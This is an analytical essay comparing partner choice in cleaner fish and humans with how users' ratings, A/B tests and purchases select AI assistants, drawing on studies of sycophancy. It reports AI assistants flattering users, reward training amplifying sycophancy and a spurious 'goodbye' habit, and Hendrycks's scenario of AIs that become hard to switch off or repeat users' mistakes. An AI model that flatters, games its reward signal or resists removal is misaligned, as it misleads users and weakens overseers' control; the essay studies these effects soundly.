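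Bshary and Würth watched 12 cleaner fish in the Red Sea for 112 hours and compared the effects of touch and ordinary inspection on each client species. Touch was better at stopping passing clients in 12 of 13 species, at holding clients that wanted to leave in 26 of 27, and at stopping clients that swam off after a bite in 12 of 14. Touch therefore weakens the client's main defence, which is to leave.

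If cleaners used touch to compete for customers, choosy clients should get more of it than residents. Bshary and Würth found no significant difference between the two, but predators, which could eat the cleaner, did get more. Bshary and Würth conclude that market theory does not help to explain touch, although it explains other parts of the relationship. Touch seems to influence the client already present more than it attracts clients from elsewhere.

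Some cleaners may also use touch to improve their reputation. Bshary observed 47 adult cleaners at Ras Mohammed in Egypt and compared five that bit choosy clients unusually often with 11 normal ones. About half of the biters' interactions with small resident clients involved only touch. After these, the next interaction ended with a client jolting in 70% of cases, compared with the 55% expected by chance. Bshary thinks the biters were kind to small clients to attract larger ones that were watching, and then bit those. The evidence is suggestive at best, because there were only five biters and he arrived at this explanation partly after seeing the data.

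A later experiment gives it some support. *Reputation management promotes strategic adjustment of service quality in cleaner wrasse* reports that injections of the stress hormone cortisol made cleaners touch small clients more, but only cleaners from socially complex reefs, and the effect was barely significant. In any case, the biters in Egypt did not fool every client, since clients avoided them more often than they avoided normal cleaners.

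### Is touch good for the client?

The biologist George Losey suggested that clients visit cleaners for the pleasure of being touched and gain little or nothing else. Biologists took this seriously because for a long time they could not show that cleaning made clients healthier. *Do cleaning organisms reduce the stress response of client reef fish?* recounts an early experiment in which many clients left a reef within days of the removal of its cleaners, and those that stayed often had fungal infections. But the experiment had no control reef, and several attempts to repeat the result failed. It took long-term experiments with controls to show that cleaners increase the diversity of fish on a reef. Clients visited cleaners thousands of times a day throughout this dispute, but the frequency of their visits did not show whether the visits were good for them.

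Losey's idea now looks too strong. Grutter (2001) found that clients seek cleaners because they have parasites (*Parasite infection rather than tactile stimulation is the proximate cause of cleaning*). The cleaners' touch might still make clients stay longer than is good for them, and Bshary and Würth's results address this possibility.

Touch may also be good for fish in itself. *Body tactile stimulation intensifies appeasement behavior in a cichlid fish* summarises experiments in which massage by a model cleaner reduced stress in client fish. Clients find the touch pleasant, which depends on the opioid system, as in humans. Nile tilapia, farmed fish that are not clients of cleaners, fought less after seven days of contact with silicone bristles, and long-term contact made them grow faster.

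So touch can benefit a client as well as please it. But a model cleaner or a row of bristles does not take mucus afterwards, as a real cleaner can. On the reef, touch leaves a client better off only if the relief from stress outweighs the loss of whatever the cleaner takes while the client stays, and none of these experiments compared the two.

Among the species compared in *Gene losses, parallel evolution and heightened expression confer adaptations to dedicated cleaning*, touching clients evolved only in the group whose members prefer mucus to parasites. A cleaner that prefers parasites has less need to calm its clients, because it wants to eat what they want removed.

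### A fish that only looks like a cleaner

The false cleanerfish, *Aspidontus taeniatus*, looks very much like the cleaner wrasse but neither cleans nor massages its clients. Some fish let it approach or even ask it for cleaning, and it then bites their fins. Fujisawa, Sakai and Kuwamura found in *The false cleanerfish relies on aggressive mimicry to bite fish fins* (2020) that it does this mainly where other food is scarce. Otherwise it often feeds on fish eggs, worms and clams.

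Appearance is a useful shortcut for clients as long as most fish that look like cleaners do clean. A mimic can benefit from the trust that real cleaners have earned without ever cleaning a client. Watching a fish at work is a better test than looking at its stripes, because a mimic would have to do some cleaning to pass.

### When a preference feeds a display

In mate choice, a display can become extreme even if it brings the chooser nothing useful. Suppose a male bird with a long train has a 50% chance of surviving to breed, and a male with a short one 80%. If females mate at random and every surviving male fathers four young on average, a long train is a disadvantage, because long-trained sons leave an average of 2 young and short-trained sons 3.2.

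Now suppose that most females have come to prefer long trains, so that a surviving long-trained male fathers seven young and a short-trained one two. Long-trained sons now leave 3.5 young on average, and short-trained sons 1.6. A female who ignores the train will have longer-lived sons but fewer grandchildren. She does better by choosing as the others do, even though the train gives her no food or protection and makes her sons more likely to die young.

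Baumard and colleagues describe how the preference and the display can strengthen each other in this way. They add that females may also get good genes, because a male in poor condition might not manage an impressive display. In that case the display carries useful information. It is hard to tell which is happening from the females' choices alone, because they would prefer the longer train either way.

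Client fish, like ants choosing among plants, don't breed with their partners, so they can't get caught in this loop. A client that prefers a bad cleaner just loses mucus, and natural selection should gradually weaken a preference that regularly leads to this loss. Partners can still exploit a preference that evolved for another reason, as the false cleanerfish does, and selection may take many generations to correct this.

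### Why not merely seem moral?

Humans have many more ways to pretend than fish do. The classic example is David Hume's eighteenth-century "sensible knave", who agrees that honesty is a good general rule but cheats whenever he can safely profit from it. If people choose partners by reputation, it seems the knave should do best, because he gets the same partnerships as an honest person and also profits from cheating.

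Robert Trivers (1971), the economist Robert Frank (1988), and Dan Sperber and Nicolas Baumard (2012) broadly agreed that the safest way to get a good reputation is to deserve it. Trivers argued that people should distrust someone who makes amends out of calculation, because the same calculation may later favour cheating.

Baumard and colleagues develop this into a two-step account. First, partner choice favours those who share costs and benefits fairly, for the reasons in the models above. Selfish motives are enough to produce this fair sharing. Second, the fair sharers compete to be chosen, and those who care about fairness for its own sake have an advantage.

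Suppose someone is choosing between two people who have both been reliable so far. One respects others' interests when it benefits him, and the other because she thinks it right. The second is a better partner because she is less likely to cheat when she could gain from it. A chooser who can tell them apart, even imperfectly, will prefer her. Someone with her disposition could do well even if nobody else had it, as long as others were already looking for good partners. By contrast, someone who is merely willing to share loses out in a population where nobody reciprocates.

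This argument works only if people can detect each other's motives. Baumard and colleagues think they can, since people reveal their motives in many small ways and one mistake can be very damaging. In an experiment they cite, people judged a hospital administrator who had to choose between saving a boy's life and saving the hospital a million dollars. They thought worse of an administrator who took a long time to decide, even if he saved the boy, because the hesitation suggested that he might have chosen otherwise.

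For choice to reward good partners, cheating must also be a poor gamble. Suppose that cheating once gains 1 and being discovered loses 200 in future cooperation. Cheating then brings an average net gain only if the chance of discovery is below 0.5%. A knave who thinks the chance is 0.1% when it is really 1% loses an average of 1 each time he cheats. An honest person misses some opportunities to cheat safely but never makes this mistake. Baumard and colleagues add that working out the odds each time takes mental effort. However, a knave who was always right about the odds would still do better than an honest person.

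Choosers have some reason to trust signs of guilt and generosity, because faking these feelings is hard to keep up. People form their opinions of someone from many occasions, including ones when that person did not know anyone was watching, and they tell each other what they have seen. If the signs attracted partners and were easy to fake, natural selection should favour people who showed the feelings without having them, and choosers would have no reason to trust them.

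That reply seems right about most people, but it depends on how well choosers detect pretence compared with how well fakers pretend. Baumard and colleagues acknowledge that intelligent sociopaths make concessions and can be generous when it serves them. They also report a study in which 122 school students guessed how their classmates had shared money in an anonymous game. The guesses were better than chance, and more accurate for friends and for classmates the students disliked than for the others. People can therefore judge character to some degree, and do it best with those they know well, but they may still be wrong quite often.

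Competition to be chosen favours partners who treat their choosers well, but it gives them no direct reason to treat anyone else well. Baumard and colleagues remark that nobody looks for a partner who would sacrifice his partners' interests for the greater good of a larger group, though some philosophers may admire him.

### Honesty and vigilance

Heintz, Karabegovic and Molnar (2016), in *The Co-evolution of Honesty and Strategic Vigilance*, use the term strategic vigilance for the abilities with which people predict whether a possible partner will cooperate. In their view, people do this largely by working out the partner's intentions. Past benefits are a poor guide once the situation changes, since someone may have been generous only because he expected to meet his partner again. If they are unlikely to meet again, only his intentions indicate what he will do.

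Honesty and vigilance then drive each other's evolution. As choosers get better at reading intentions, candidates have to appear well-intentioned as well as behave well. If choosers are accurate enough, the best way to appear well-intentioned is to have good intentions. Heintz and colleagues think people would do badly if they relied on calculation alone, because they overvalue immediate gains and overlook many of the later rewards of good conduct. They suggest that people instead evolved a desire to think well of themselves, and judge their own behaviour as a vigilant partner would.

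Their evidence comes from experiments in which people cheat, but only a little. Participants roll a die in private and get more money for some numbers than for others. Many report a number that pays somewhat more than the one they rolled, but only about 2.5% claim the highest-paying number regardless of their roll. In a follow-up, 61% of people unfamiliar with the experiment did not suspect this partial lying. Participants also cheat more when they can pass off a lie as a mistake, and less after a reminder of moral standards.

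The participants limited their cheating even though nobody could have caught them, which fits the idea that people act as if a vigilant observer were watching. But they stopped at roughly the point where a lie would no longer be plausible. If other people's vigilance shaped human honesty, it may have left people fairly comfortable with cheating that is too small or too ambiguous for others to notice.

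### What choice needs in order to reward benefit

Together, the fish example and the human argument suggest that choice rewards partners who provide benefits when choosers can observe those benefits, when the benefits are hard or risky to fake, when reputations spread, and when leaving is easy. Each condition can be met to varying degrees.

Harm is easiest to observe when it is immediate. A client feels a cleaner's bite at once, and others can see it jolt, but it probably has no such direct sign of how many parasites the cleaner left behind. Faking is hard when it takes most of the work of the real thing, and risky when the faker would lose much more by being exposed than he gains by faking. A partner who expects to deal with each chooser only once has little to lose from exposure unless other choosers find out.

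Reputation can replace contracts when people learn how others have behaved. Baumard and colleagues cite medieval merchants in Europe and Jewish jewellers in New York, who traded very valuable goods without binding institutions because a cheat would have lost future business. But reputation depends on what people have noticed, and if they have mostly noticed charm, charming partners will get good reputations. Being able to leave easily helps choosers only if they can tell that they have a reason to go, and it also helps cheats if their new partners don't know their reputation.

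These conditions depend on each other, as a small calculation shows. Suppose a unit of effort wins a supplier *q* new choosers if spent on real service and *a* new choosers if spent on appearances. A supplier that spends it on appearances also has a probability *p* of being exposed and losing *L* choosers. Real service then brings the larger expected net gain when *q* > *a* − *pL*.

Let q = 0.3, a = 0.5 and p = 0.05, so that appearances attract more choosers than real service does and exposure is rare. If exposure drives away only the deceived chooser, appearances are still worth 0.45 and real service 0.3. If that chooser warns five others and all six leave, appearances are worth only 0.2, less than real service. If leaving is so troublesome that only three of the six go, appearances are worth 0.35, again more than real service. If choosers learned to recognise good service reliably enough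 to raise q above 0.5, real service would be worth more even without any risk of exposure.

The number of competing suppliers does not appear in this inequality. More competition gives suppliers a stronger reason to do whatever already attracts choosers. It should therefore improve service where choosers tell each other about suppliers and can leave easily. It may make service worse where choosers are easily charmed and seldom find out that they were served badly.

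## What is being selected when users choose among AI assistants?

When a client fish leaves a cleaner that bites, the cleaner loses a meal, and cleaners that lose many meals tend to have fewer offspring. Users' choices affect AI assistants less directly. People rate answers, take part in A/B tests, vote on public leaderboards and pay for subscriptions, and each of these choices can shape the next model. The choices differ in what people choose between, how much they know when they choose, and what carries over to the next model.

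### How choices reach the next model

Ratings apply to single answers. In preference training, people usually compare two or more answers to the same prompt. A separate model, called a reward model, learns to predict their judgements and gives each answer a score. In the most common method, the gap between two scores determines the predicted chance that people will prefer one answer to the other. Answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and an answer that scores one point higher has a 73% chance. The raters are often paid annotators who follow the provider's guidelines. They judge an answer by reading it, usually without finding out whether its advice would have worked.

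Providers can also train assistants on the reactions of ordinary users. Meta's chatbot lets users attach a heart emoji to an answer, though only about one message in a thousand gets one. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model on a million examples to predict which answers would get a heart. They then trained three versions of an assistant that differed only in how much this prediction counted in training. A training run took one to two days on 256 graphics processors, so a provider can change a model within days of collecting the reactions. Training changes the model's weights, and later versions can start from those weights.

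An A/B test compares whole versions of an assistant. Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to one of three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. The version that gave predicted hearts a moderate weight got 9.7% more hearts than the version that ignored them, and the version that gave them the most weight got 28% more, or about 128 per 100,000 messages instead of 100. Each user saw only one version, so no user compared them. Meta made the comparison and decided what to count. It could instead have counted how long people chatted or whether they came back the next day.

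Small differences between versions only show up in large samples, so how long a test takes depends on traffic. Even with a million prompts per version, the true figure behind the 9.7% could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 19%. After the test, the winner can replace the other versions and become the starting point for new ones. *The Nature and Units of Social Selection* (Hodgson and Knudsen, 2006) distinguishes subset selection, which keeps part of an existing set, from generative selection, in which the survivors also give rise to new variants. A single A/B test is subset selection, so it can't produce a better version than the best one the developers put into it.

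Public leaderboards compare models from different providers. On the best-known kind, a visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one of them. The site turns the votes into a ranking, which settles over days or weeks. Voters can't be swayed by brand or price, but they usually see only a short exchange and may not be typical users. A high rank doesn't change a model's weights, but it attracts customers and publicity, which gives developers a reason to choose or train their next model to win votes.

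People who pay for an assistant choose among providers. They can draw on weeks or months of use, which is more than a rater or voter has. But they choose a whole package that includes the price, the app and the brand, and they may not know which version of the model they are using. Subscriptions usually change month by month, and the money takes even longer to produce a new model. Revenue pays for computing power and staff, but the provider still has to work out what users liked, and the next model may have little in common with the one they paid for.

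### The Price equation

The population geneticist George Price published an equation in 1970 that applies to all of these processes. He thought of selection broadly, and wrote in a manuscript from about 1971 that economic selection "causes the rise and fall of firms and products" (quoted on the blog On Memetics, 2015).

Suppose that each assistant i handles a share qᵢ of all conversations and has some trait zᵢ, such as how much it flatters. Its relative fitness wᵢ is its share at the end of a period divided by its share at the start, so an assistant whose share doubles has a w of 2. Its trait may also change during the period, by Δzᵢ. The change in the average trait is then

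Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(wΔz).

The covariance, Cov(w, z), measures how much w and z rise and fall together. It is positive if assistants that flatter more tend to gain share. The other term is the average change in z within the assistants, weighted by their shares at the end of the period. *Price's equation made clear* calls the covariance term "selection" and everything else "transmission". So users' choices raise a trait only to the extent that it covaries with being chosen, and transmission can add to that effect or cancel it.

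In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) derives the Price equation by rearranging the definition of a change in an average. If primes mark values at the end of the period, the change is Σqᵢ′zᵢ′ − Σqᵢzᵢ, which equals Σ(qᵢ′ − qᵢ)zᵢ + Σqᵢ′Δzᵢ. Since qᵢ′ = wᵢqᵢ, the first sum is the covariance and the second is the transmission term.

Suppose two assistants each handle half of all conversations and score 2 and 6 for flattery, an average of 4. A year later the more flattering one handles three quarters of conversations, so its w is 1.5 and the other's is 0.5. If neither score has changed, the covariance is 1 and the average has risen to 5. But suppose the provider of the more flattering assistant also cut its score from 6 to 4 during the year. The transmission term is then 0.75 × (−2) = −1.5, and the average falls from 4 to 3.5 even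 though users moved towards the more flattering assistant.

The Price equation holds for any set of numbers, so it shows what to measure but can't predict which traits will spread. Frank also shows that common machine-learning methods have the same structure. The equation can therefore describe preference training, in which one set of weights changes and no population of models competes. It can also describe selection at several levels at once. If fitness, w, is measured by a year of purchases, the transmission term includes any changes to each assistant that resulted from its provider's ratings and A/B tests that year.

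### Choosing the best of ten versions

The same arithmetic shows how choice can raise appeal while lowering benefit. Suppose a provider makes ten versions of an assistant and keeps the one that users score highest. A version's score is its benefit plus its appeal. Both follow a bell curve, with a standard deviation of 1 for benefit and 2 for appeal, so the versions differ more in appeal than in benefit. The top version has a w of 10 and the others have a w of 0, so the covariance term is the winner's trait value minus the average of all ten.

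The highest-scoring of ten assistants is expected to score 1.54 standard deviations above the average. If benefit and appeal are uncorrelated, with variances of 1 and 4, the variance of the score is 5, so the expected lead is 1.54 × √5 = 3.44. Benefit accounts for a fifth of the variance and therefore for a fifth of this lead. Users who choose the top scorer gain 0.69 in benefit, but most of the lead, 2.75, is appeal.

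Now suppose the correlation is −0.6, perhaps because the more helpful versions also point out more of the user's mistakes. The covariance between benefit and appeal is −0.6 × 1 × 2 = −1.2, and the variance of the score drops to 1 + 4 − 2.4 = 2.6. The winner is ahead by 1.54 × √2.6 = 2.48. Benefit's covariance with the score is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2, and appeal's is 4 − 1.2 = 2.8. Multiplying each by 2.48/2.6 gives a fall of 0.19 in benefit and a rise of 2.67 in appeal. Choosing among more versions makes this worse; with 100, benefit falls by 0.31 and appeal rises by 4.35.

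In this example, benefit falls only if the correlation is below −0.5, which is minus the ratio of benefit's standard deviation to appeal's. If the standard deviations were swapped and the correlation stayed at −0.6, benefit would rise by 2.67 and appeal would fall by 0.19. Choice should therefore work better for users when the options differ a lot in real quality. That may be true more often of rival providers' models than of the versions in an A/B test, which are often the same model with small changes.

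In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove similar results for preference training, of which RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is a common form. When training pressure is weak, sycophancy changes roughly in proportion to its covariance with the reward among the answers the model already gives. When only the best of N answers is kept, the change in a trait g is exactly N × Cov(g, Uᴺ⁻¹), where U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than a given answer. The ten-version example is the case where N is 10 and the traits follow bell curves.

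The researchers also tested how often public reward models score agreement with a user's mistake above correction of it. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken belief, and had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30–40% of these prompts, the reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score. When the researchers kept the highest-scoring of N answers, sycophancy increased with N on those prompts, but on the rest it decreased and the answers became more accurate.

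Their analysis identifies two further limits on the effect. One is that selection needs variation in the model's answers. The change in sycophancy is proportional to the share of answers that agree with the user's mistake times the share that correct it. This product is 0.25 if the model does each half the time, and about 0.02 if it corrects the user 98% of the time. A model that already corrects the mistake almost every time is therefore hard to make sycophantic in this way.

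The other limit is that the strength of raters' preferences matters, as well as how often they prefer agreement. Suppose that in nine comparisons out of ten, 60% of raters prefer the agreeing answer, and in the tenth, 99% prefer the correction. The standard scoring method gives corrections the higher average score, because the one strong preference outweighs the nine weak ones. So a few cases of flattery that raters recognise as clearly harmful can teach a reward model to favour corrections.

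In Meta's experiment, one trait, saying goodbye, spread because it was correlated with hearts. Users often gave a heart at the end of a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The word appeared in 0.72% of answers from the version that ignored predicted hearts and in 2.8% of answers from the version that gave them the most weight. The latter version sometimes said goodbye for no reason.

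The score from Meta's separate reward model for helpfulness fell by 4% in the moderate version and 16% in the version with the most weight on hearts, even though Han and colleagues generally found hearts and helpfulness to be positively correlated. They attribute the drop to a limited training budget, because optimizing more for hearts left less of it for helpfulness. A trait that developers had been selecting for directly can therefore decline when they give more weight to what users like, even if the two are positively correlated.

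### Does competition breed good assistants or selfish ones?

The economist Tyler Cowen takes a fairly optimistic view. Marginal Revolution's *Consumers vs. mates as a source of selection pressure* compares consumers with animals choosing mates. Cowen suggests that some women may prefer "cads", and that their genes may still spread because their sons sleep around too. He sees nothing comparable when someone buys an AI model. A buyer who likes the model will probably buy the next one, and the revenue helps similar models spread. Cowen thinks this rewards usefulness but also sycophancy, and he sees both in existing models.

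He calls the pressures on AI models "relatively benign" overall, but sees military demand as a major exception. Military buyers want models that kill effectively and follow orders, and some of those orders will be bad. He thinks this danger comes from people rather than from the models' own tendencies, and suggests that a large consumer market could help counter it.

Cowen is right that a user who picks a bad assistant gets no advantage in return, whereas the mother of a cad might. But a preference can do harm without spreading by inheritance. In the ten-version example, users' tastes stay the same, and their choices still lower benefit. Whether consumer pressure is benign depends on how strongly an assistant's usefulness correlates with how much it pleases users.

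In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) expects a much worse outcome. He applies the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread more than others. AI systems meet all three, and Hendrycks argues that competition among companies and armies will make the selection intense. He calls an AI selfish if it behaves in ways that spread its own information to people's detriment, whether or not it intends to.

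One of his examples compares an AI that is easy to switch off with one that people have built into their daily work. People will get rid of the easy one more often, so over time the survivors will be hard to remove. He also points out that an AI can spread by appearing useful even if it isn't. If people reward an AI for saying what they think is true, it will learn to repeat their mistakes to them.

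In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that Lewontin's conditions are too weak to support this conclusion. They point out that dog breeding also meets those conditions and has produced many gentle and obedient breeds. Selection tends to produce selfish animals when it is blind, meaning nobody decides which ones reproduce. In domestication, people decide, and the results depend on what they want. Since providers decide which models to develop and release, Boudry and Friederich consider AI domesticated. They add that domesticated does not mean safe, because people have also bred fighting dogs and could do the same with military AI.

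They would agree with Hendrycks if AIs "went feral", copying themselves and competing without human control. In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry discusses a newer paper by Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry that makes a similar distinction. In their breeder scenarios, people set the criteria and control reproduction, while in ecosystem scenarios selection arises without human control. Boudry thinks we are further from ecosystem scenarios than Müller, Steels and Szathmáry suggest.

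Hendrycks had anticipated the point about breeding, arguing that breeders in a competitive market have little freedom because a company that selects for safety can lose to one that selects for performance. Boudry and Friederich answer with the example of aviation, where airlines competed for passengers who cared about safety, and flying became much safer with the help of regulation. That example is encouraging, but plane crashes are public and obvious failures, while a user may never discover that an assistant gave poor advice. Competitive pressure to improve safety may therefore be much weaker for assistants than it was for airlines.

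Boudry and Friederich have the better argument about instincts such as self-preservation, as long as people control which models get copied. But their argument gives little reason to expect that AI assistants won't be sycophantic. Breeders get the traits they select for, including those they select for by accident, and a provider that selects for users' approval may get flattery. Boudry and Friederich themselves mention that firms can win by manipulating consumers into buying. The hard-to-remove AI in Hendrycks's example could also arise without blind selection, since a provider may want its product to be hard to leave.

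### Where the comparison with nature fails

When an AI assistant attracts users, the provider gets the money and the model need not gain anything, whereas a cleaner fish that attracts clients eats better itself. The provider may even retire a model that is still popular. This difference matters for Baumard and colleagues' account of morality, in which people came to care about fairness because those who cared got better partners and left more offspring. An assistant's disposition can spread only indirectly, if it affects something that raters, voters or customers respond to and the provider then carries it into the next model.

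Traits also move between providers. Boudry and Friederich note that companies often borrow ideas from competitors, especially when some publish their models openly. A cleaner fish can't take on the genes of a more popular cleaner, but a provider that is losing users can copy what its users like about a rival. Bad providers can therefore reform instead of going out of business, and faults that users like can spread as easily as strengths.

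The choice is also mostly the user's. In the models that led to equal splits, either side could refuse the other and look for a better partner. Providers can set prices and close accounts, but an assistant normally serves whoever turns up. It doesn't leave a rude or ungrateful user for a nicer one, so users face little pressure to be good partners, and any pressure towards good conduct falls on the provider.

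Finally, developers design assistants by their own standards as well as by users' preferences. All three of Meta's versions also had rewards for helpfulness (weighted 0.7) and safety (weighted 0.3), based on expert annotators' judgements. The weight on hearts was never more than 0.3. Han and colleagues relied on the safety reward partly because users seldom reacted well when the assistant refused a request, even if it was right to refuse, so training on hearts alone would have selected against those refusals.

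Natural selection has no independent standard to correct what choosers prefer, but the developers of an AI assistant can apply one. An assistant's good conduct is therefore weak evidence that users' choices produced it. The developers may have built it in themselves, and may have had to protect it from the effects of users' choices.

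## Do users choose the assistant that helps them most?

According to the Price equation, users' choices make assistants more beneficial only if the assistants that help users more also tend to gain users. Researchers can test part of this by giving people assistants that differ in one respect, such as how much they flatter, and recording which ones people choose or rate higher. Benefit is harder to measure because it includes effects that may take months to appear. Most experiments use a rough substitute, such as whether people make better decisions or finish their work sooner.

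### Advice on personal problems

People seem to like an assistant that takes their side in a dispute, even when they were in the wrong. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute from an online forum, whose members had agreed that the person in their position was in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with an assistant that either approved or disapproved of what they had done.

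Participants rated the sycophantic replies 9–15% higher in quality. In two of the experiments, they also trusted the assistant 6–9% more and rated their likelihood of using it again for similar questions 13% higher. Yet the sycophantic replies made them more certain they had been right and less willing to apologise or change their behaviour. Their willingness to repair the relationship was 10% lower after the live conversations and 21–28% lower after the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read sycophantic ones.

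Participants described the sycophantic assistant as "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the disapproving one. In one experiment, participants who believed that an AI had written the reply rated it lower than those who believed that a person had, but it influenced their judgement just as much.

In these experiments, Cheng and colleagues told one assistant to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite, according to a 2025 preprint of the study. The second assistant criticised even people who had behaved well, so some of the difference in ratings may reflect a dislike of unfair criticism rather than a liking for flattery. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral assistant because people often took neutral replies as approval. For the imagined disputes, the forum's verdict gives some idea of what good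 advice would be, but nobody knew who was right in the real ones. Each participant saw only one kind of reply, so the experiments measured ratings and intentions, not choices between assistants.

In *Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), 500 people described a personal situation and discussed it briefly with three assistants, labelled only A, B and C. A sycophantic assistant supported the user's views, a neutral one presented several perspectives without taking a side, and a third questioned the user's reasoning. When participants said which one they would most like to continue talking to, 54.6% chose the sycophantic assistant, compared with about a third if they had chosen at random.

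People who chose the sycophantic assistant were especially likely to say that it understood them best and was easy to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say that the assistant they chose gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging assistant were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice. The choice had no consequences for the participants, and they made it after only three turns with each assistant, before they could have acted on any advice.

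In a separate experiment, 391 people rated either the sycophantic or the neutral assistant on several kinds of support. The sycophantic one scored higher for understanding and validation, but the two did not differ significantly for practical advice and new perspectives. So users can tell that an assistant is more supportive without being more informative, at least when researchers ask about the two separately. A provider that records only which assistant users prefer can't tell whether they are responding to support or information.

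People's choices also fit poorly with what they say they want from AI. Ibrahim and colleagues asked another 228 people how important various kinds of support would be from someone close to them or from an AI system. They valued emotional support and validation much more from people than from AI, but valued practical advice about equally from both. Yet feeling understood was one of the main reasons people gave for choosing the sycophantic assistant. Dhaliwal and colleagues found a similar mismatch in experiments where students admired others for choosing generous partners but mostly chose rich partners themselves.

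Feeling understood may be a benefit in itself, just as a cleaner's touch can relieve a client fish's stress. To test whether this benefit lasts, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of the three assistants or to no assistant for three weeks. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it about personal problems. Compared with users of the neutral assistant, users of the sycophantic one found their conversations more helpful and felt better after them. But they felt no better understood by other people, and although they spent about as much time with others, they were slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 versus 5.70 on a seven-point scale).

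The harm was therefore small, and the conversations were about situations where agreeing was likely to be a bad idea, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. Ibrahim and colleagues also found, in a study of 1,099 people, that a single conversation with the sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more than a conversation with the neutral one did. This suggests that some of the effect Cheng and colleagues found may have come from the disapproving assistant making people more apologetic. But the two studies tested different questions, so they don't directly contradict each other.

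### When users do not want more flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found slight evidence that making an ordinary assistant more sycophantic makes it less popular, which we wouldn't expect if users always preferred more sycophancy. They gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much tax someone owed or how much to share with a stranger. Participants said which way they were leaning, then made some decisions on their own and others after talking to an assistant for a few minutes.

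The assistant had either ordinary instructions or extra ones to help participants feel confident about their leaning. The share of its arguments that supported the participant's leaning was 62% with ordinary instructions and 77% with the extra ones. After each conversation, participants rated how useful and enjoyable it was, and said whether they wanted the same assistant or a different one for a later conversation. The researchers acted on this choice for 1% of participants, which gave everyone a reason to answer honestly.

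On five-point scales, the more sycophantic version scored 0.07 points lower for usefulness and 0.03 points lower for enjoyment. The share of participants who wanted to use it again was 1.5 percentage points lower, which was only marginally significant. That share was 5.6 points higher for OpenAI's GPT-5.2 than for its older GPT-4o, nearly four times the difference that the extra instructions made.

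In this experiment, users slightly preferred the version that helped them more. On questions with a correct answer, participants were more accurate after talking to the ordinary assistant than when deciding alone. The more sycophantic version mentioned fewer facts and gave the right answer less often. The ordinary assistant also brought the choices of people with opposite leanings closer together, even though it favoured each person's leaning. Most of the 249 researchers Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed expected the assistant to push those choices further apart.

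Conlon and Schwardmann also sent the opening messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies. Every model, on average, raised more arguments for the user's leaning than against it. But sycophancy showed no significant trend after 2024, and about three quarters of the models were less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant in the experiment. This suggests that competition for users had not been steadily making models more sycophantic in this respect. It is weaker evidence about what users want, since providers may limit sycophancy for other reasons. The comparison also covered only first replies, so it would miss any tendency to give in later in a conversation.

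### Why the results differ

One explanation is that users have a preferred level of agreement and that existing assistants are already close to it. Suppose a user likes an assistant best when 65% of its arguments support her, and likes it less the further it is from that level. She will prefer an assistant at 62% to one at 20% or one at 77%. She would seem to want more agreement if an experiment compared the 62% assistant only with the 20% one, and less if it compared the 62% assistant only with the 77% one.

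The experiments covered different ranges of agreeableness. The sycophantic assistant in Cheng and colleagues' live study approved of users' actions about as often as commercial models did, so the alternative was much less agreeable than what people were used to. Ibrahim and colleagues had a second model remove any validating language from the neutral assistant's replies, which probably also made it less agreeable than a normal product. Conlon and Schwardmann tested agreeableness from about the normal level upward.

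Conlon and Schwardmann did not test a version that was less sycophantic than the ordinary assistant. Their results don't show whether users would have liked one, and they say that people may not dislike sycophancy as such. If users do have a preferred level, competition should stop assistants from flattering far beyond it, but that level may still be higher than is good for users. In the study, the more of an assistant's arguments opposed the user's leaning, the closer together it brought people with opposite leanings. If this reflects better information, as Conlon and Schwardmann suggest, an assistant that users found a little too critical might have helped them more.

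The tasks also differed. Someone estimating a tax bill has little reason to care whether the assistant agrees with her first guess, and participants in that task earned a bonus for a correct answer. Someone who has fallen out with a friend may want the assistant to say she behaved well. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were more interested in talking to an AI about complex questions and questions with correct answers than about moral ones. So users probably reward accuracy when they want to solve a problem and reassurance when the problem is personal, but no experiment has offered the same people the same assistants for both kinds of problem.

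Users may also expect some flattery and allow for it. If an assistant always rates business plans two points too high, a user who knows this can subtract two and correctly read a 7 as a 5. If a new version adds four points, the same plan gets a 9, and a user who still subtracts two will think it deserves a 7. Conlon and Schwardmann propose a model of this kind, which would explain why the ordinary assistant still helped people and why the more sycophantic version helped them less. It also fits their finding that the ordinary assistant brought choices closer together among people who used AI at least weekly than among other participants.

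Users can correct for flattery by subtracting a few points from an assistant's scores, but only if better plans still get higher scores. If the assistant gives every plan a 9, the scores won't help users tell a good plan from a bad one.

### How users notice flattery

Some users notice sycophancy. Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana (2026), in *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI*, collected 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments made in the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users complained about stock praise, such as an assistant calling an ordinary question "beautiful" or "perfect". Others became suspicious when ChatGPT's answer changed depending on how they phrased the question.

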